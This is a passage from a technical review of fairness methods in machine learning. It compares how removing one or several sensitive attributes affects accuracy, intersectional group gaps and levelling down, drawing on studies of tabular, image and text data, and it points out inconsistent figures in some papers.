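A trade-off curve avoids this by plotting accuracy against the gap, or against leakage, for the same models at many penalty strengths. One method is clearly better than another only where it has a smaller gap at equal accuracy, or higher accuracy at an equal gap. Cerrato and colleagues drew such curves for eight methods. Most of the methods performed about equally well on most datasets in the curves for decisions, but they differed much more clearly in the curves for leakage.

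If a single number is needed, one can fix an accuracy, choose the setting of each method that reaches it on validation data, and compare the gaps on test data. A limit on the loss of accuracy, like the 10% limit that Subramanian and colleagues used, gives a looser comparison, because one method may lose the full amount and another less.

Choosing settings on the test data would favour whichever method was tried with the most settings. If eleven settings have the same true gap, and each measured gap has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the smallest measured gap will be about 3 points below the true one on average. Errors on the same test set are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but it still grows with the number of settings. Each setting on a curve also needs several training runs, because Reddy and colleagues found that some methods gave quite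 different results when only the random seed changed.

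## What accuracy has been lost in experiments, and which groups paid?

In theory, removing another attribute can never reduce the minimum loss of accuracy. Experiments instead measure how much accuracy a particular method lost while removing some of the information. Partially removing two attributes can reduce accuracy less than thoroughly removing one, so a change in accuracy means little without the change in the gap.

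### One attribute compared with two

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest direct comparison between targeting one sensitive attribute and targeting two. The researchers applied 11 methods to five tabular datasets about income, reoffending, credit default and health care use. Each dataset has two sensitive attributes, sex and either race or age. The methods change the training data, the training process or the predictions, but none edits a learned representation. The researchers trained four kinds of model and repeated every experiment 20 times.

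| Average relative change | One attribute | Both attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −2.1% | −2.4% |
| Precision | −2.3% | −2.4% |
| Recall | +1.3% | +0.5% |
| F1 | −0.8% | −1.7% |

Chen, Sarro and colleagues conclude that handling a second attribute barely reduces accuracy any further but doubles the drop in F1. Most of that increase comes from one method, Prejudice Remover, which adds a penalty to the training loss. Its F1 fell by 3.4% with one attribute and 10.4% with two. The average drop across the other ten methods was 0.6% with one attribute and 0.9% with two.

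Another possible reason the second attribute reduced accuracy so little is that many methods did little to narrow the gaps between intersectional groups. When targeting both attributes, they narrowed the widest gap in 6.7% to 98.3% of scenarios, depending on the method. The three most reliable methods lost only 0.2% to 0.4% of accuracy, but they reduced the intersectional gap in positive predictions by just 20% to 29%.

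Targeting one attribute widened the gap on the other in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic records to the training data. Both figures, which Paraschou and colleagues cite as evidence of spillover, include any increase in the gap, however small. A method with no effect on the other attribute would produce an increase about half the time by chance. Large, statistically significant increases occurred in 29.1% of scenarios on average, in more than 60% for three of the methods and in less than 5% for five others.

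Correcting for one attribute can harm a group that is disadvantaged on another. One of the three worst methods changes uncertain predictions, giving favourable outcomes to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the advantaged group. Chen, Sarro and colleagues explain that white women and non-white men often have uncertain predictions, because each belongs to one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. Correcting for sex therefore gives white women more favourable outcomes and non-white men more unfavourable ones, which widens the race gap.

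They also found less harm in datasets where people advantaged on one attribute tended to be advantaged on the other. This evidence is thin because all the correlations between attributes lay between −0.07 and 0.10. Two similar health datasets had almost the same correlation, but methods widened the other gap in about 69% of scenarios on one dataset and 50% on the second.

### Up to four attributes in a learned representation

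*Fair Domain Generalization with Heterogeneous Sensitive Attributes across Domains* (2025) does change the representation. Its method, SISA, trains one model that can drop any chosen set of sensitive attributes and still work on new kinds of images, such as faces with a hair colour missing from the training data. One part of the representation serves the task, and each sensitive attribute has its own part. With two or three attributes, the researchers divided the space in proportion. With four, accuracy fell, so they gave 768 of the 1,024 numbers to the task and only 64 to each attribute. The attributes had apparently left too little space for the task, a problem that the shared subspace in FCRO was designed to avoid.

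The researchers compared SISA with FATDM, an older method that trains a separate model for every set of attributes. The table shows both methods' average results for predicting "Attractive" in CelebA photographs, over the four single attributes and the six pairs. The unfairness score measures differences between groups, and lower is better.

| | AUC, one attribute | AUC, two attributes | Unfairness, one attribute | Unfairness, two attributes |
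|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATDM | 85.8 | 82.9 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| SISA | 85.0 | 84.8 | 0.006 | 0.0004 |

When a second attribute had to be removed, SISA lost almost no accuracy and FATDM lost almost three points. FATDM's unfairness score also fell by four fifths, so some of its accuracy loss may come from more thorough removal rather than from the extra attribute.

Removing the last traces of unfairness lowered AUC far more than removing the rest. When the researchers raised SISA's fairness penalty from 0.1 to 1, its unfairness score fell from 0.39 to 0.002 and AUC fell by only 0.2 points. Raising the penalty to 5 brought the score to zero to four decimal places, but AUC fell by another 3.6 points.

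The researchers saw no pattern linking the number of sensitive attributes to accuracy or fairness across their five prediction tasks, which had two to four such attributes each. The tasks also differed in their images, labels and choice of attributes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of attributes.

### Separate and combined attributes at the same limit

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, compared ten methods by setting a limit on the gap and recording the best performance each method achieved within it. Two of the methods change representations, namely the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues and LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues. The other eight change data, training or predictions. The gap is the largest relative distance between any group's rate and the overall rate:

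$$\max_g\left|\frac{\text{rate in group } g}{\text{overall rate}}-1\right|.$$

In the main test, models predicted public health insurance coverage from US census data. With no fairness method, the gap in average predicted scores was 0.17 across the groups defined by each attribute separately and 0.48 across the intersectional groups. At the same limit on the gap in true positive rates, models performed better when the limit applied to each attribute separately, as expected, because that requirement is looser.

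The size of the loss depended heavily on the method. One penalty on the predictions kept the ordinary model's AUC of 81.2 at every limit, while the prototype method reached only 63.0. However, the software for the prototype method accepts only one binary attribute, so it could not target the groups in the harder tests. (For yes-or-no decisions, the paper gives the ordinary model a larger gap on separate attributes, 0.50, than on intersectional groups, 0.31. That is impossible under the definition, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.)

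### Earlier results side by side

The next table collects results from earlier sections. All the methods listed change the representation, and each row compares a method with the ordinary model from the same study. Performance is accuracy in percent unless otherwise stated, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Study and task | Attributes removed | Performance before → after | Gap before → after |
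|---|---|---|---|
| Nicollier and colleagues, joint conditioning: "Attractive" | Gender, age | 80.1 → 75.2 | Four groups: 29.0 → 12.8 |
| Shi and colleagues: "Attractive" | Gender, black hair, pale skin | 78.3 → 75.9 | Gender: 40.5 → 13.5 |
| Deng and colleagues: fluid around the lungs | Race, sex, age | AUC 86.3 → 85.8 | Eight groups: 22.4 → 10.7 |
| Bose and Hamilton: film ratings | Gender, age, occupation | Rating error 0.865 → 1.01 | Gender leakage (AUC): 0.71 → 0.51 |
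| Mogharabin and colleagues, KINDER with native head: hospital deaths | Gender, race, age | 91.9 → 92.0 | Intersectional: 46.6 → 44.8 in one run, 70.8 → 72.2 over three |
| Subramanian and colleagues, INLP for all groups: hate speech | Gender, age, location, race | F1 80.6 → 73.7 | Largest violation: 33.8 → 19.9 |
| Elhabebe and colleagues: glaucoma | Race, gender, ethnicity, language | AUC 68.4 → 74.0 | Average of four: 10.5 → 8.7 |

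The number of attributes removed doesn't predict the loss. Nicollier and colleagues lost 4.9 points when they removed two attributes, while Deng and colleagues lost half a point of AUC when they removed three. How closely the attributes are related to the task probably matters more. Ordinary models had gender gaps of 31 and 41 points when predicting "Attractive", which suggests that they relied heavily on gender or something closely related to it.

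The two studies that lost no performance, on hospital deaths and glaucoma, also changed the gaps least. Deng and colleagues came closest to a large reduction with little loss. They halved the gap and lost half a point of performance, but they had resampled the data to make the original gap larger.

### Gains and losses on tabular data

An average loss of accuracy doesn't show which groups bore it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on each group separately in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. They used five tabular datasets and four kinds of model, which gave 32 tasks with one sensitive attribute and 12 with two. Their methods change data, training or predictions rather than a representation.

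In the two-attribute tasks, the four intersectional groups were ranked by how often their members had favourable labels in the training data. The table shows how many of the 84 cases (seven methods on 12 tasks) had a statistically significant rise or fall.

| Group | Positive predictions: rose | Positive predictions: fell | True positive rate: rose | True positive rate: fell | False positive rate: rose | False positive rate: fell |
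|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 | 41 | 16 | 39 | 16 | 34 |
| Second | 23 | 25 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Third | 38 | 12 | 35 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 4 | 43 | 4 | 55 | 5 |

Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern because the least favoured groups usually gained while the most favoured group usually lost. But the gains and losses did not cancel out. One method, MirrorFair, raised the overall rate of positive predictions by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

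More positive predictions can also mean more errors. The least favoured group's false positive rate rose in 55 of the 84 cases, so more unqualified people in that group received the favourable outcome. Chen, Li and colleagues count this as a benefit, which makes sense if the outcome is release from custody. But a borrower who receives a loan and can't repay it may be worse off.

They also tried to avoid the losses by applying MirrorFair only to the two less favoured groups. Compared with applying it to everyone, this raised the most favoured group's rate of positive predictions in 8 of 12 tasks and made no significant difference to the two less favoured groups. Accuracy was similar in 9 tasks, but the gap in positive predictions was wider in 6. The approach requires knowing each person's group and treating the groups differently, which a classifier that receives only a jointly invariant representation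 can't do.

### Levelling down in images and text

Studies of images and text have found a worse pattern, in which the gap narrows because the better-off group does worse and no group gains. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CelebA with gender as the sensitive attribute and increased a penalty on the gap in true positive rates. As the gap narrowed, accuracy fell even for the group where it was already lowest.

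Their explanation splits each group's expected error into three parts: noise in the labels ($N$), systematic error by the model ($B$) and error from fitting one particular training sample ($V$). The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

$$\big|(N_0+B_0+V_0)-(N_1+B_1+V_1)\big|.$$

A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, and most image datasets record only one label per image, so $N$ and $B$ nearly vanish. The remaining term, $|V_0-V_1|$, appears only on new images. Because the network makes hardly any errors on the training images, a penalty on differences in error rates has almost nothing to correct there. The penalty can still narrow the gap on new images by making the network worse, since a classifier that guesses at random has the same true and false positive rates in every group.

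Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that this is why their tabular results differed. Their models still made errors on 9% of the training data on average, so the methods could move errors from one group to another.

The argument applies to penalties on error rates, but not directly to penalties on leakage. A network with no training errors can still encode gender, so an adversary still has something to remove. Removing it may or may not help the worst-off group.

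Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on that question in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, which compares two methods that change the representation, an adversary and INLP, with two that change the training. The table shows results for recognising smiles in CelebA, with sex, "Young", "Attractive" and "Pale Skin" as the sensitive attributes. The best-off and worst-off groups are the intersectional groups with the lowest and highest false positive rates.

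| | Balanced accuracy (%) | False positives, best-off group (%) | False positives, worst-off group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 81 | 8 | 36 |
| Adversary | 80 | 7 | 32 |
| INLP | 80 | 9 | 34 |
| FairGrad (reweights groups) | 77 | 14 | 39 |
| Fair MixUp (blends examples from different groups) | 80 | 8 | 37 |

Maheshwari and colleagues define a method as levelling down if either the best-off or the worst-off group does worse than under the ordinary model. INLP levels down here because it harmed the best-off group, although it helped the worst-off group. Only FairGrad narrowed the gap while harming both groups. The two representation methods did best for the worst-off group, but their gains of 2 and 4 points are no larger than the ordinary model's standard deviation of 4 points between runs. When models predicted anxiety from text, INLP lowered the worst-off group's rate from 50%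 to 49%, and the adversary raised it to 53%.

The benefit to the worst-off group also shrank as the researchers added attributes. On CelebA, the best method beat the ordinary model by 26 points for this group with one attribute, but by only 3 points with four, when the adversarial method was the only one ahead. The worst-off group did worse under every method as the number of attributes grew. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this to having fewer training examples per group. Some of the decline is also arithmetic, because when a group is split in two, at least one half must do as badly as the whole or worse.

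### A measure meant to expose levelling down

A common measure of intersectional fairness, differential fairness, is the logarithm of the best-off group's performance divided by the worst-off group's, so it doesn't measure how well either group does. Suppose one model is right for 50% of the worst-off group and 60% of the best-off, while another is right for 65% and 95%. Differential fairness is 0.18 for the first and 0.38 for the second, so the first looks fairer even though the second is more accurate for both groups.

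Maheshwari and colleagues therefore proposed a score that also counts the worst-off group's performance. If $w$ is the performance of the worst-off group and $b$ that of the best-off, their score is

$$\mathrm{IF}_\alpha=\alpha\,(1-w)+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1-b}{1-w}.$$

Lower scores are supposed to mean greater fairness, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the worst-off group. But the last term is reversed. It is highest, at 1, when the two groups do equally well, and falls to zero when the best-off group's results are perfect. With $\alpha=0.5$, this formula gives the ordinary model in the table a score of about 0.29, close to the published 0.31, so the error seems to affect the results as well as the text.

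Subtracting the ratio from 1 would fix the direction, but the score would then hide the clearest case of levelling down in the table. FairGrad would score 0.52 and the ordinary model 0.57, so FairGrad would look fairer even though it harms both groups. The ordinary model would get the better score only if $\alpha$ were above about 0.82, but Maheshwari and colleagues recommend values of 0.25 to 0.75. Publishing $w$ and $b$ is simpler and shows the harm directly.

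### Levelling down on tabular data and in practice

Tomar (2025) found levelling down on tabular data too. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* compared methods on four US census tasks, with groups defined by race, sex and both together. The worst results came from a method that chooses a separate threshold for each group to achieve equalized odds, changing only the predictions. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off intersectional group. Balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative labels equal weight, fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off group.

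Equalized odds helps to explain this, because it limits every group to what is achievable for the group whose labels are hardest to predict, and adding groups can only tighten that limit. Tomar's data had about a dozen intersectional groups large enough to measure, while the study by Chen, Li and colleagues had four. In that study's two-attribute tasks, a similar correction significantly raised the least favoured group's true positive rate in three of 12 cases and lowered it in none.

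However, an auditor would rarely recommend the models that did the most harm. Tomar looked at every case where the threshold method narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point. The model's accuracy was within one point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7% of these cases.

Levelling down can also occur in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery to reduce differences between demographic groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change reduced the measured differences but raised costs for advertisers, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's targets did not require the total number of people reached to stay the same.

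*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down results from mathematical convenience and is not an inevitable consequence of fairness. Improving results for the worst-off group can take more time and new data, and may not always be possible. Zietlow and colleagues generated additional training images for whichever group was doing worst, and its accuracy improved.

### When accuracy rises after removal

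On data like the training data, removing information can't improve the best possible classifier, so reported gains need another explanation.

A study that uses the same settings for every method can make its baseline look weaker than it is. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, used more than 10,000 GPU hours to compare 13 methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets, with one sensitive attribute each. Most methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat the ordinary model. They also found that the choice of optimiser and whether the network was pretrained consistently affected the results.

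RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images without using sensitive attributes, helped both groups most consistently. It improved results for both on all seven datasets, though the average accuracy gap widened on five. Extra variety in the training data may also explain some of the gain that Elhabebe and colleagues reported for glaucoma, since their method trains on several rewritten versions of each patient's notes. Training an ordinary model on the same rewritten notes would show how much. However, halving the adversary's weight eliminated nearly all the gain in AUC, which suggests that removing the sensitive attributes mattered, or that the result depended on careful tuning.

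LAFTR had the most mixed effects of the representation methods in Tan and colleagues' comparison. On test images, it helped both groups on three datasets, harmed both on one, and helped the better-off group while harming the worse-off one on the other three.

Removing a shortcut can improve accuracy if the shortcut fails on the test data, as with GMBM on coloured digits. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds photographed against land or water, the background predicts the species in training but not in testing. Ten of the 13 methods were more accurate than the ordinary model on Waterbirds, but only two were on CelebA, one of them by 0.01 points. Tan and colleagues warn that such datasets may make fairness problems look easier than they are.

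Some gains disappear on test data because researchers chose the model that performed best on validation data. One method in the benchmark, which retrains a network's last layer, improved results for both groups on the validation images of all seven datasets, but on the test images of only two.

Noise can also make a method appear to help or harm. Chen, Sarro and colleagues report that their three best methods improved both intersectional fairness and performance in 30% to 40% of cases. But each case was a single run, and a method with no effect would improve both in about a quarter of runs if the two measures varied independently. Tomar measured such noise by rerunning ordinary training, without any fairness method, using a new seed and a new sample of people. Among the reruns where a race or sex gap appeared to shrink, 55% also appeared to harm an intersectional group.

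A gain in accuracy can also be real if the training labels are biased. Suppose half the students in each of two groups will pass an exam, but teachers predict that 50% of one group and only 30% of the other will pass, wrongly predicting that a fifth of the second group will fail. A model that copies the teachers' predictions is 100% accurate on their labels but only 80% accurate on the second group's exam results. Correcting the model would lower its accuracy on the teachers' labels and raise it on the exam results.

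Using data on 856 students, Defrance and colleagues trained models on people's predictions of how the students would do at school, then compared the models' outputs with both those predictions and the students' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate on the predictions but more accurate on the actual results. Methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the predictions, which were biased, did worse on the actual results. The usual practice of comparing methods on biased labels can therefore favour the wrong method. Few datasets contain both kinds of label, and those that do are often small.
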